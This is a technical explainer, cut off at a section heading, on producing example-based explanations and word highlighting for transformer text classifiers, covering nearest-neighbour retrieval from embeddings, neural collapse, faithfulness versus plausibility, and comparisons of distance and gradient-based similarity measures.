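# Explaining a transformer classifier's decision with similar training examples and highlighted words

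## What is being explained, and the two kinds of explanation

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, abusive or acceptable, or one of a dozen kinds of patent. Since about 2018, people have usually built one by starting with a transformer, a type of neural network, that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and adding a small output layer that produces one score per class. The resulting transformer classifier returns a label and a probability, but does not show why the text got that label.

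People who must act on a label often need to know why the classifier chose it. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes how online platforms commonly screen posts with an automatic classifier and send the doubtful ones to human reviewers. A reviewer who sees only "abusive, 88%" has little information for judging the post. Two common kinds of explanation provide more. An example-based explanation shows training texts that resemble the text in question, together with their labels. Word highlighting colours the words of the text according to their effect on the decision. Both are post-hoc methods, meaning a developer can add them after training without changing the classifier.

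### From a post to a label

Suppose a football forum uses a classifier to sort posts into "acceptable" and "abusive", and someone writes, "The ref was a clown again tonight." The developers built the classifier on the base version of BERT, a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018).

Software first splits the post into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces. It then adds a special classification token (CLS) at the start. Each token becomes a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, that encodes which token it is and its position in the sequence.

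These vectors pass through 12 layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes how relevant every other token is to each token, and mixes their vectors in proportion to that relevance. A small feed-forward network then transforms each result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the equations. After a few layers, the vector for "clown" also depends on "ref", so it would be different in a post about a circus. The CLS token doesn't stand for a word, so its vector comes to hold what the layers mix in from the rest of the post. The CLS vector that leaves the last layer is the final-layer embedding, h, a list of 768 numbers for the whole text.

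What remains is simple arithmetic. The classification head multiplies h by a table of weights W, with one row of 768 weights per class, and usually adds a constant per class:

z = Wh + b

This gives one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes. If the forum post scores 1 for "acceptable" and 3 for "abusive", the probability of "abusive" is e³ / (e¹ + e³), or about 0.88.

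Before the developers can use the network, they have to fine-tune it, which means training it further on posts that people have labelled. Fine-tuning adjusts all 12 layers and the head. It matters for explanation because, as Devlin and colleagues warn, the CLS vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning. The forum's labels therefore help determine which posts end up with similar embeddings.

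Not every classifier takes its embedding from the CLS token. The documentation of *ModernBERT*, a newer encoder of the same family, offers the average over all tokens as an alternative, and notes that in some layers the CLS token has no direct access to the far end of a long text. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) pools over several tokens and layers, on the view that the final CLS vector leaves out useful information. Researchers still use the plain design, however. For *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of online gender-based violence from Africa and the Levant, they fine-tuned encoders with a single linear layer on top of the CLS or pooled vector. In every design, the embedding to explain is the one that enters the head, because neighbours computed from another vector would not reflect the input on which the head bases its decision.

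Classifiers built from large language models follow the same plan. These models process text from left to right, so each token's vector reflects only that token and those before it, and only the last token's vector reflects the whole text. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, therefore attach a linear head to the last token's final-layer vector. Averaging over tokens instead changed their F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms, by no more than 0.01. On a patent task with five classes, a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.860 and a BERT model specialised for patents reached 0.854. The Llama model handled about 2 texts a second on their hardware and the BERT model about 36, which partly explains why BERT-size classifiers are still used. A developer can also prompt a language model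 to write the label as text, but this method has no separate classification head, so what follows applies to it less directly.

The linear head is also why we look at neighbours. If the embeddings of two texts differ by a small vector d, their scores differ by Wd, which is small too. But with two classes, the probability depends on h only through one weighted sum of its 768 numbers, so two posts can have embeddings that are far apart and still get identical probabilities. Two posts can also rank as neighbours largely because they share a topic or length, even when neither affects the score.

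### What the reviewer sees

For the post about the referee, an example-based explanation might show the reviewer these three posts from the training set:

| Training post | Label |
|---|---|
| What a clown of a ref | abusive |
| Ref needs his eyes tested, useless idiot | abusive |
| Same ref as last week, same result | acceptable |

They are the nearest neighbours of the new post: the k training texts, here with k = 3, whose final-layer embeddings lie closest to its own. Word highlighting would show the post itself, with bold type standing in here for colour:

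The **ref** was a **clown** again tonight.

In a real display, "clown" might be dark red and "ref" a paler red, because removing "clown" lowers the probability of "abusive" a lot and removing "ref" lowers it somewhat. Words that raise the probability of "acceptable" would get a different colour.

The table shows which training texts the model places near this one, and the coloured sentence shows which words move the score. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) sorts explanation methods by the question behind each. For explanations that use examples, the question is which training examples influenced the prediction. Influence is a stronger claim than nearness, and a list of neighbours does not establish it.

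Both displays are also local, meaning they explain only one decision. The reviewer learns from the coloured sentence that "ref" counted against this post, but not whether it counts against every post about referees.

### Where the two methods came from

Both ideas are older than transformers. In 1999, Rich Caruana and colleagues had a small neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, but doctors could not see its reasons. Keane and Kenny (2019) recount in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* that Caruana's group took the activations of the network's hidden layer for a new patient, computed their Euclidean distance to the activations for every patient in the training set, and proposed showing the doctor the closest cases. The same method, applied to a transformer, produced the table above. The 1999 paper reported no detailed results and no user trials.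 As of 2019, across the 21 distinct systems of this kind that Keane and Kenny found, still fewer than five papers had adequately tested whether the cases helped anyone.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) helped make the method known in deep learning. Lipton credits Caruana's group and compares the method to the way doctors cite case studies to support a treatment.

Word highlighting owes much of its popularity to LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME deletes words at random, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model whose weights determine the highlight colours. It needs no access to the classifier's internals. In little-cited work from the mid-2000s, Nugent and Cunningham had already varied the features of a single case, recorded a network's outputs and fitted a linear model to them. They then used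 the weights of this model, one of the earliest local linear explanations, to search for similar past cases that would serve as better examples.

### Three meanings of "what the model uses"

A reviewer who asks what the classifier used to reach its decision could mean one of three things, and arguments about explanations go wrong when people switch between these meanings.

In the plainest sense, the classifier uses words in the input. It used "ref" if removing "ref" from a post changes the score. Anyone who can run the classifier can check this, one post at a time.

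A researcher may instead mean features in the embedding. One combination of its 768 numbers may increase when a post contains insults, and another when it mentions match officials. The head gives each combination its own weight. These features need not correspond to single words. For example, "clown" may raise the insult feature in this post but not in one about a birthday party.

An explanation may instead concern the training examples that shaped the classifier's weights. The direct way to test an example's effect is to remove it, retrain the classifier and compare the two predictions. Retraining for each of thousands of posts is far too slow, so researchers turned to influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted more or less in training.

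Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinctions in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They separate attribution to input features, to training data and to internal components such as neurons, attention heads and layers. This last category is broader than features of the final embedding. They argue that the three kinds of research rely on shared techniques, chiefly perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. They may well be right about the techniques, but the three kinds of attribution can still give different answers for a single decision.

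The confusion arises most easily with nearest neighbours. The method selects training posts by the similarity of their embeddings, so the posts it lists may not be the ones that shaped the classifier's decision, though readers naturally assume they are. Suppose the forum's training set holds forty near-copies of "What a clown of a ref". They would fill the top of the list, yet removing any one of them and retraining would change almost nothing, because thirty-nine would remain. A mislabelled post with a less similar embedding could have had more effect on the weights. How often neighbours are also influential examples has to be tested by experiment.

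Highlighting is also incomplete, because the colour on "ref" shows that the word moved the score but not why. The forum's moderators might have collected most of their abusive posts from match-night threads, where everyone talks about the referee. "Ref" would then be a spurious cue, meaning a feature that goes with a label in the training data but has no real bearing on the task.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

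Suppose the developers dislike the highlighting on "ref" and change the display to highlight only "clown". Reviewers would probably find the new version more convincing, but it would be less accurate about the classifier.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between the plausibility and faithfulness of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still uses both terms for much larger models and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone achieve their goal.

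A faithful explanation can look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of messages it had not seen in training. For one message, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. However, "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The highlighted words exposed a spurious cue that the classifier's high accuracy had hidden.

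It is more worrying when an explanation helps users but misrepresents the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking displays and doubt the others, and their own decisions would improve, but every highlight would give a false account of what the classifier did. Similarly, a developer could choose the three training posts by counting shared words, without using the classifier's embeddings, and the table might look just as good.

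This is why Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. People can judge only whether an explanation looks right, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A forum reviewer could make the same mistake, though with less at stake.

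An explanation probably can't be perfectly faithful, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only local fidelity for LIME, meaning agreement with the classifier's behaviour on texts close to the one being explained. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, instead of simply judging it faithful or unfaithful. The forum would therefore need to measure how reliable the coloured words and the neighbours are for its own classifier and posts, and they may be more reliable on plain insults than on sarcasm.

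## Retrieving similar training examples

The reviewer's table of similar posts is easy to produce. After fine-tuning, the developers run every training post through the classifier once more, without changing its weights, and save each post's final-layer embedding. When a new post arrives, they compute its embedding and find the k closest saved embeddings.

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) did this for image classifiers. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) applied the idea to text, using an older type of network than BERT. The version below comes from *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (Rajani, Krause and colleagues, 2020). They fine-tuned BERT and the closely related RoBERTa for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another,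 contradicts it or does neither.

### Building the index

An embedding of 768 numbers takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a forum with 100,000 training posts needs about 300 megabytes of storage.

Before searching, Rajani and colleagues standardise the vectors. Some of the 768 numbers vary much more than others across the training set, and without this step they would dominate every distance. For each position in the vector, the developers compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the training posts, and replace h with

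h̃ = (h − μ) / (σ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the training set is large, a sample of it is enough to estimate μ and σ. New posts go through the same formula with the same μ and σ. The step has a cost, though: a number that barely affects the class scores now counts as much towards the distance as one that largely determines them.

The standardised vectors then go into an index, a data structure for fast search. Rajani and colleagues used FAISS, an open-source library for such searches. Papernot and McDaniel used an approximate method that compares the new item only with stored vectors likely to be close, so it may miss the nearest one. Wallace and colleagues switched to a slower, more accurate search to get accurate explanations. That seems right at the forum's scale, because comparing one post with 100,000 others takes about 77 million multiplications,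 which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second.

Rajani and colleagues estimate that retrieval is about 300 times faster than influence functions on training sets of under 2,000 examples, and the gap grows with the size of the set. Some researchers combine the two by computing influence only for a text's nearest neighbours, as Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe in their review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. The combination saves a lot of time but misses influential examples far from the text.

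### The neighbours' vote

The neighbours also yield a prediction of their own. Let dᵢ be the squared Euclidean distance between the standardised embeddings of the new post and of neighbour i (other distances are possible, and they change the list). Each neighbour gets a weight

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the k neighbours. This is the softmax function again, applied to negative distances so that closer neighbours get more weight. The temperature T controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The probability of a label y is the total weight of the neighbours that carry it:

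p(y) = Σ wᵢ, over the neighbours i with label y

Suppose the three posts in the reviewer's table have squared distances of 1, 2 and 4.

| Training post | Label | d | Weight at T = 1 | Weight at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a clown of a ref | abusive | 1 | 0.705 | 0.378 |
| Ref needs his eyes tested, useless idiot | abusive | 2 | 0.259 | 0.342 |
| Same ref as last week, same result | acceptable | 4 | 0.035 | 0.280 |

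The vote for "abusive" is about 0.96 at T = 1 and 0.72 at T = 10. As T grows, it approaches the unweighted share of two posts out of three, or 0.67.

Real distances are much larger. After standardising, each of the 768 numbers has a variance of about 1, so the squared distance between two random training posts averages about 2 × 768 = 1,536. If two neighbours' squared distances differ by 10, then at T = 1 the closer one gets about 22,000 times the weight and effectively decides the vote alone. T therefore has to suit the scale of the distances, and Rajani and colleagues tuned it on validation data.

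The weights depend only on the differences between the squared distances. Squared distances of 101, 102 and 104 give the same weights as 1, 2 and 4, because the extra 100 cancels out. A post that resembles nothing in the training set can therefore still get a vote of 0.96. The display should also show how far away the neighbours are, preferably compared with the usual distance between a held-out post and its neighbours.

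### CLS vector or average

Rajani and colleagues compared the CLS vector with the mean and the maximum over all tokens, and the CLS vector improved performance the most. This is expected if the embedding to explain is the one that enters the head, so the index should hold averages when a classifier's head takes an average.

Which vector that is depends on the implementation, so the code is worth checking. Some implementations of BERT pass the CLS vector through one more dense layer before the output layer. The classifiers in *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025), built on large language models, have a head of three dense layers that produce 512 numbers, then 256, then two class scores. Similar vectors are sure to get similar scores only if the computation after them is simple, so the 256 numbers that enter the last layer are probably the best ones to index.

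### Last layer or earlier layer

Rajani and colleagues found that the last layer worked best for BERT and RoBERTa, though they also tried layers that earlier research had identified as good at capturing meaning.

Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, got a different result with ResNet18, an image classifier. They replaced its output with a vote among the k nearest training images, using each of its 20 convolutional layers in turn to find those images. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the middle layers gave the most accurate votes, which in several cases beat the original network. On CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, votes from layers 16 and 19 matched the network's accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15.

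These findings conflict less than they seem to. CIFAR-10 is the hardest of the three image tasks, and its good layers were near the end. Deciding whether one sentence contradicts another is probably harder still, and the middle layers of BERT may not yet separate the answers. Early CLS vectors are also poorly suited to finding neighbours, because before the first layer the CLS vector encodes only the token and its position, so it is identical for every text. Averaging over the tokens would probably work better in BERT's early layers.

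Retrieved examples can produce the right vote and still show a reviewer almost nothing about the particular input. For a photograph of a blue car, Dong and colleagues found that early layers retrieved pictures with similar colours, and middle layers retrieved cars with a similar bonnet and headlights. Some of the neighbours from the last few layers shared little with the test car beyond having wheels.

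The forum's developers face the same trade-off. Neighbours from a middle layer may look more like the new post, but later layers may discard that resemblance before the head computes any scores. If the developers show these neighbours at all, they should present them alongside the list from the last layer, as posts that the network represents similarly partway through.

### Neural collapse

Training can make late-layer neighbours less informative. The training loss falls as the classes move apart, but does not depend directly on separating posts within a class. If training continues after the classifier gets almost every training example right, the final-layer embeddings often approach a regular pattern called neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues first documented in 2020.

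*Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the four properties of Neural Collapse. The embeddings of each class shrink towards their class mean. The class means spread out evenly around the overall mean, like the corners of an equilateral triangle when there are three classes. Each class's row of weights in the head lines up with that class's mean. The classifier ends up picking the class whose mean is nearest to the input's embedding.

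For retrieval, the shrinking matters most. Researchers measure it with

NC1 = (1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

K is the number of classes, Σ_W describes the spread of embeddings around their class means, and Σ_B describes the spread of the class means. The dagger stands for a kind of matrix inverse, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so NC1 is roughly the spread within classes divided by the spread between them.

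If NC1 reached zero, every abusive training post would have the same embedding. A new post would be equally far from all of them, so the reviewer's table would show a random selection. For an insult to a referee, it might show a threat to a player and a slur against a visiting fan. The examples would all vote for the same label but have nothing else in common. Standardising the embeddings would not help, since identical vectors stay identical.

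Real training never brings NC1 all the way to zero, and the evidence on how close fine-tuned language models come is mixed. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tracked NC1 while fine-tuning BERT-base on toxic comments and on natural language inference. NC1 fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual training. This is reassuring, but the vectors they measured for the comments had 168,960 numbers (220 × 768), so they seem to have measured the vectors of all 220 tokens together. A standard BERT head receives only the CLS vector, which could collapse while the others kept their spread.

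In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) examined CLS vectors on a task that sorts questions into 50 types. They divided the vectors into non-overlapping clusters, each containing a single label. BERT-base needed 162 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 afterwards, so nearly every class had become one cluster. This is a weaker result than collapse, because a single cluster can still be wide and have internal structure.

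They also found that, on tasks that label individual words, fine-tuning made the geometry of the training and test data less alike. In part-of-speech tagging with a small BERT, the correlation between the distances among classes in the two sets fell from 0.96 to 0.72. This could make retrieval less reliable, because retrieval compares a new text with training texts, and fine-tuning has fitted only the training texts' embeddings to their labels.

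Collapse also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Zhao and colleagues found that AdamW, a common choice for fine-tuning transformers, did not produce full collapse in small image networks. But in one comparison NC1 still fell by 97% with AdamW, against 99% with plain stochastic gradient descent, and AdamW failed mainly on other properties. Those networks trained for 200 passes through the data, while BERT fine-tuning usually takes three to five, so a fine-tuned BERT may collapse less. Wu and Papyan's *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) also lists equal class sizes and noise-free labels among the conditions for collapse. The forum probably has neither, since most posts are acceptable and moderators disagree about the rest.

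Severe collapse thus seems unlikely after a short fine-tuning run, but the developers can easily check for it by computing NC1 on their own CLS vectors. They can also take some insults aimed at referees and see whether the nearest abusive posts mention referees more often than abusive posts in general do. If not, training for less time may help. Using vectors from only one or two layers earlier may not help, because classes may be almost as tightly clustered there as in the final layer. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the spread within classes shrinks steadily through the earlier layers and then levels off.

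Some researchers tighten the classes on purpose. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *KNN-BERT*, trained BERT with an additional loss that pulls together texts with the same label and pushes the others apart. They then mixed the neighbours' vote into the prediction:

s = (1 − φ) × (the head's probabilities) + φ × (the neighbours' vote)

Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 72.6% on a small entailment dataset, but only from 92.7% to 93.1% on sentences from film reviews. The vote also helped the classifier withstand an attack program that swapped words in longer film reviews. Ordinary BERT's accuracy fell to 24.7%, while KNN-BERT using the vote alone had 52.7% accuracy.

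Grouping each class tightly in the embedding space helps the neighbours' vote predict the right label, but it can make those neighbours less useful as examples. To avoid a similar problem, Li and colleagues pulled together only selected pairs, because using every pair might damage the semantic information in the embeddings. When φ is above zero, their system also uses the neighbours' labels to calculate its prediction, so a list of neighbours shows part of how the decision was made, which it doesn't in an ordinary classifier.

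### How many neighbours

Published values of k vary widely. Rajani and colleagues used 16 for training sets of 1,666 and 8,330 sentence pairs and 64 for a set of about 163,000. Papernot and McDaniel used 75 at each layer, as did Wallace and colleagues, who found that the exact value made little difference. Li and colleagues found the same once k was large enough. Dong and colleagues chose 10 as a compromise between accuracy and a short explanation. In their experiments, the choice of layer affected accuracy far more than k did.

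Most of these researchers chose k to get accurate votes, but 75 posts are too many to read when judging one. The forum could let 50 posts vote and show only the nearest three, as long as it also shows the result of the full vote. Rare classes need a smaller k. If only 20 training posts belong to a class, then with k = 75 at least 55 of the neighbours must come from other classes, however well the network separates the classes.

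### Whether to hide neighbours with other labels

Showing only neighbours that share the predicted label makes the explanation look stronger than a mixed list would, but it hides how many of the nearest examples have a different label. The reviewer would see three abusive posts beside "abusive, 88%" even if 47 of the 50 nearest posts were acceptable.

Papernot and McDaniel treat neighbours with other labels as the main sign that a prediction may be unreliable. For a new input and a candidate label, they find the 75 nearest training examples at every layer and count how many have a different label. They make the same count for each example in a held-out set, using its true label. The candidate label's score is the share of held-out examples with a count at least as high. The label with the highest score becomes the prediction, and that score is its credibility.

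Suppose the forum did this with all 12 layers of BERT. Each post would have 900 neighbours, counting repeats. Suppose also that 200 of a post's neighbours were not abusive, and that only 5% of held-out posts had 200 or more neighbours that disagreed with their true label. The label "abusive" would then score 0.05. If "acceptable" scored even lower, the prediction would be "abusive" with a credibility of 0.05, regardless of the probability the head gave.

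On distorted images and images from classes absent from the training data, credibility stayed below 10%, while the networks' own probabilities were between 20% and 50%. Replacing the output layer with neighbours lowered accuracy only from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits. Wallace and colleagues found a similar drop for text, from 86.7% to 86.6% on film-review sentences. Neither experiment used a transformer, and CLS vectors from early layers might add more noise than useful warning.

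Forum reviewers should therefore see the nearest posts regardless of label. If this confuses them, it would be better to show two short lists than to filter by label. One list would give the nearest abusive posts and the other the nearest acceptable posts, with the distance of each post.

The developers must also decide whether "label" in the table means the one a moderator assigned or the one the classifier now predicts for that training post. Where these differ, it makes sense to show both, because the moderator may have mislabeled the post.

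### When the vote and the classifier disagree

The head and the vote use the same embedding, but with two classes, the head divides the whole space with one flat boundary, while the vote depends only on nearby training posts. They are therefore most likely to disagree close to the boundary, or where the local labels don't follow the overall pattern.

To test whether the vote is more accurate in such cases, Rajani and colleagues built a classifier that uses the head's prediction when its highest probability is above a threshold τ, and the vote otherwise. On adversarial sentence pairs, which people had written to fool earlier models, this raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 44.4% to 47.9% and BERT's from 47.2% to 48.5%. On ordinary sentence pairs, BERT went from 75.7% to 75.8% and RoBERTa stayed at 82.8%, so replacing the head's unsure predictions with the vote corrected about as many errors as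 it introduced.

Sometimes the training labels are wrong. Rajani and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of a set of 1,666 sentence pairs, then flagged a nearest neighbour whenever its label differed from BERT's prediction. Of the flagged examples, 84% were mislabelled, and the method found 73% of all the wrong labels. A person would need to check about 145 examples. Ranking the training examples by loss, a common alternative, would have required checking nearly 1,100 examples, about 65% of the set, to find as many wrong labels.

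When a forum reviewer sees a disagreement, they should look at the neighbours before deciding which side to believe. Mislabelled neighbours are a reason to discount the vote and correct the training set, while distant neighbours with mixed labels suggest that the post is unlike anything the classifier was trained on.

Agreement between the classification head and the vote among similar training examples is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on the same embedding. If "ref" has become a spurious cue for abuse, the embedding will place harmless posts about referees near abusive ones, and both methods will label them abusive.

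### Embeddings from large language models

The same procedure works for a large language model with a classification head. The developers again store the vector that enters the head, which is usually the last token's vector. The first pass over the training set takes longer. At the speeds Yousefiramandi and Cooney measured, embedding 100,000 texts would take about 46 minutes with their BERT model and about 14 hours with their Llama model.

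Developers should embed the training set with the fine-tuned model, even if they already have embeddings from the original one. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples can change which texts are neighbours. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open language model, on one dataset at a time and checked whether each text's 300 nearest neighbours in the final layer came from the same dataset as the text. After training on one set of coding examples, the model placed texts from a different coding set closer together. Training on mathematics made texts from most other datasets less likely to have neighbours from their own dataset. These models learned to follow instructions and had no classification head, but a classifier's neighbours could easily shift in the same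 way.

The experiments on pooling, layers and k all used BERT-size or older networks, so their settings are only a starting point for larger models. Retrieval also requires the model's internal vectors, which companies often don't provide when they offer a model only through an online service. For the same reason, *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* could attach a classification head only to models with downloadable weights. A developer can still search with a separate embedding model, but the results will show which texts the embedding model treats as similar, rather than the classifier.

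## Choosing the distance between embeddings

Once the forum's developers have stored an embedding for every training post, they need a rule for deciding which embeddings are closest to that of a new post. The common rules each take a line or two of code, but the choice between them can easily change which posts the reviewer sees.

### Four training posts, four winners

Let h be the embedding of the new post and t the embedding of a training post. With two classes, the label depends on the weighted sum w·h = Σwᵢhᵢ, where w is the head's row of weights for "abusive" minus its row for "acceptable". If the head adds no constants, the classifier predicts "abusive" whenever this sum is above zero.

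| Measure | Formula | What counts as close |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | √Σ(hᵢ − tᵢ)² | a short straight line between the two points |
| Standardised distance | √Σ((hᵢ − tᵢ)/σᵢ)² | the same, after rescaling every coordinate to an equal spread |
| Cosine similarity | Σhᵢtᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖t‖) | a small angle, whatever the lengths |
| Dot product | Σhᵢtᵢ | a small angle, a long vector, or both |
| Head-weighted distance | √Σ(wᵢhᵢ − wᵢtᵢ)² | similar contributions to the score from each coordinate |

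Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i over the training posts. For close posts, the two similarities are high and the three distances are low.

Suppose each embedding had two numbers instead of 768. The new post is at (2, 1) and the weight vector w is (0.2, 2), so the weighted sum is 2.4 and the classifier gives "abusive" a probability of 0.92. The training set has four posts, and bold type marks the post each measure ranks first.

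| Post | Embedding | Euclidean | Standardised | Cosine | Dot product | Head-weighted | w·t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | 2.24 | 1.19 | **1.00** | 10 | 2.04 | 4.8 |
| B | (2, 0) | **1.00** | **0.89** | 0.89 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.4 |
| C | (9, −1) | 7.28 | 3.28 | 0.84 | **17** | 4.24 | −0.2 |
| D | (5, 1) | 3.00 | 1.18 | 0.96 | 11 | **0.60** | 3.0 |

B is the nearest point to the new post on the page, but it differs in the second coordinate, which the head weights ten times as heavily as the first. The classifier gives B only a 60% probability of being abusive. D is three times as far away, but all of that distance is in the first coordinate, so its score is close to the new post's. Vector A has the same direction as the new post and is twice as long, so its score is twice the new post's.

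C is a bad example. It lies on the other side of the decision boundary, so the classifier labels it "acceptable", and its angle to the new post is the widest of the four. The dot product still ranks it first only because its embedding vector is so long.

One identity connects three of these measures:

‖h − t‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖t‖² − 2(h·t)

If every training embedding had the same length, Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and the dot product would rank the posts identically. BERT's last layer ends with a normalisation step that keeps its vectors fairly similar in length, so the three measures probably disagree less in a BERT classifier than they do here.

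Cosine similarity also depends on where the origin is. Subtracting the mean of the four training posts, (5, 0.5), from every vector does not change the Euclidean distances, but cosine similarity now ranks B first instead of A. Developers who report using cosine similarity should therefore also report whether they centred the embeddings first.

### Influence functions and gradients

All five measures treat a training post as a point in space and, unlike influence functions, ignore what the classifier learned from it.

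Gradient-based methods rely on the loss, which measures how badly the classifier does on a labelled text. The loss is low when the classifier gives the text's label a high probability. The gradient of the loss has one number for each weight in the network, which is how quickly the loss would change if that weight increased. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, so a text's gradient describes how training on that text would change the classifier.

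Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, describe the version that Koh and Liang proposed in 2017. The influence of a training post is the loss on the new post after removing the training post and retraining, minus the loss before. Since retraining is too slow, the method approximates this, up to a constant factor, as

influence ≈ g · H⁻¹g′

where g is the gradient for the new post with its predicted label, and g′ is the gradient for the training post with the label in the training set. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. H⁻¹g′ estimates how the weights would shift without the training post, and multiplying by g turns that shift into a change in loss. A large positive value means that the training post supported the prediction.

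BERT-base has about 110 million weights, so its Hessian would have roughly 10¹⁶ entries. Researchers use approximations that avoid constructing the full matrix, but these can still be slow. Hanawa and colleagues left influence functions out of their tests of one image network with only 2.2 million weights because the calculation took too long.

Two simpler measures leave out the Hessian. The gradient dot product, g·g′, estimates how much a small gradient step on the training post would reduce the loss on the new one. Gradient cosine is the cosine similarity of g and g′, so the sizes of the two gradients don't affect it.

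### Three tests

Hanawa and colleagues compared these measures using three tests that they consider minimum requirements.

The model randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues devised in 2018 for another kind of explanation, checks whether a measure depends on what the network has learned. It ranks the training examples for the same input twice, once with the trained network and once with a network whose weights are random. If the two rankings are strongly correlated, the measure depends little on what the network learned.

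The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked training example has the label that the network predicted. For the identical subclass test, the researchers merged the original classes at random into two larger ones, trained a network on the merged labels, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the input. For example, if a network has learned only "animal" and "vehicle", the top-ranked example for a picture of a cat should still be another cat, not a frog. The subclass test used only inputs that the network classified correctly.

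They ran each test ten times, with 500 test inputs per run, on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. The text tasks were sorting questions into six types and news headlines into four topics. The models were logistic regression, convolutional networks, small fully connected networks and, for text, Bi-LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence in both directions. None of the models was a transformer, and the larger Bi-LSTM had about 27,000 weights.

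| Measure | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, last layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Dot product, last layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The last two columns give the average share of inputs that passed. Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine on the strength of these results.

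But these averages combine very different results. On the text tasks with the Bi-LSTM, the dot product did well on the identical class test, scoring 0.93 for questions and 0.89 for headlines, slightly better than Euclidean distance. Its low average comes from images and tables. On question subclasses, the dot product did much worse than Euclidean distance, at 0.40 against 0.76. The randomisation test also had a lenient pass mark. On one tabular dataset, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity both passed even though, for each measure, the rankings from the trained and random networks had a correlation of about 0.6.

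The subclass results for headlines are weaker than they look because four topics were merged into two classes, so a random headline with the right merged label would match the original topic about half the time. Euclidean distance scored 0.53 and cosine similarity 0.54, so the nearest neighbours in the last layer matched the topic barely more often than this random choice would. Gradient cosine did somewhat better, at 0.65.

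In one of the paper's examples, the input is a headline about John Kerry widening his lead in a California poll. Both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity in the last layer returned a headline about a hurricane approaching Florida, labeled "Sci/Tech". Gradient cosine returned one about George Bush leading Kerry in another poll, which is clearly a better match. But cosine similarity between the raw inputs, which doesn't use the trained network at all, returned the Bush headline too.

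Hanawa and colleagues present the identical class and subclass tests as tests of plausibility, so a high score does not show that the examples are faithful. A perfect score on the identical class test would even be a drawback for the forum, because the list would leave out neighbours with other labels, as a filter would.

### Why length causes trouble

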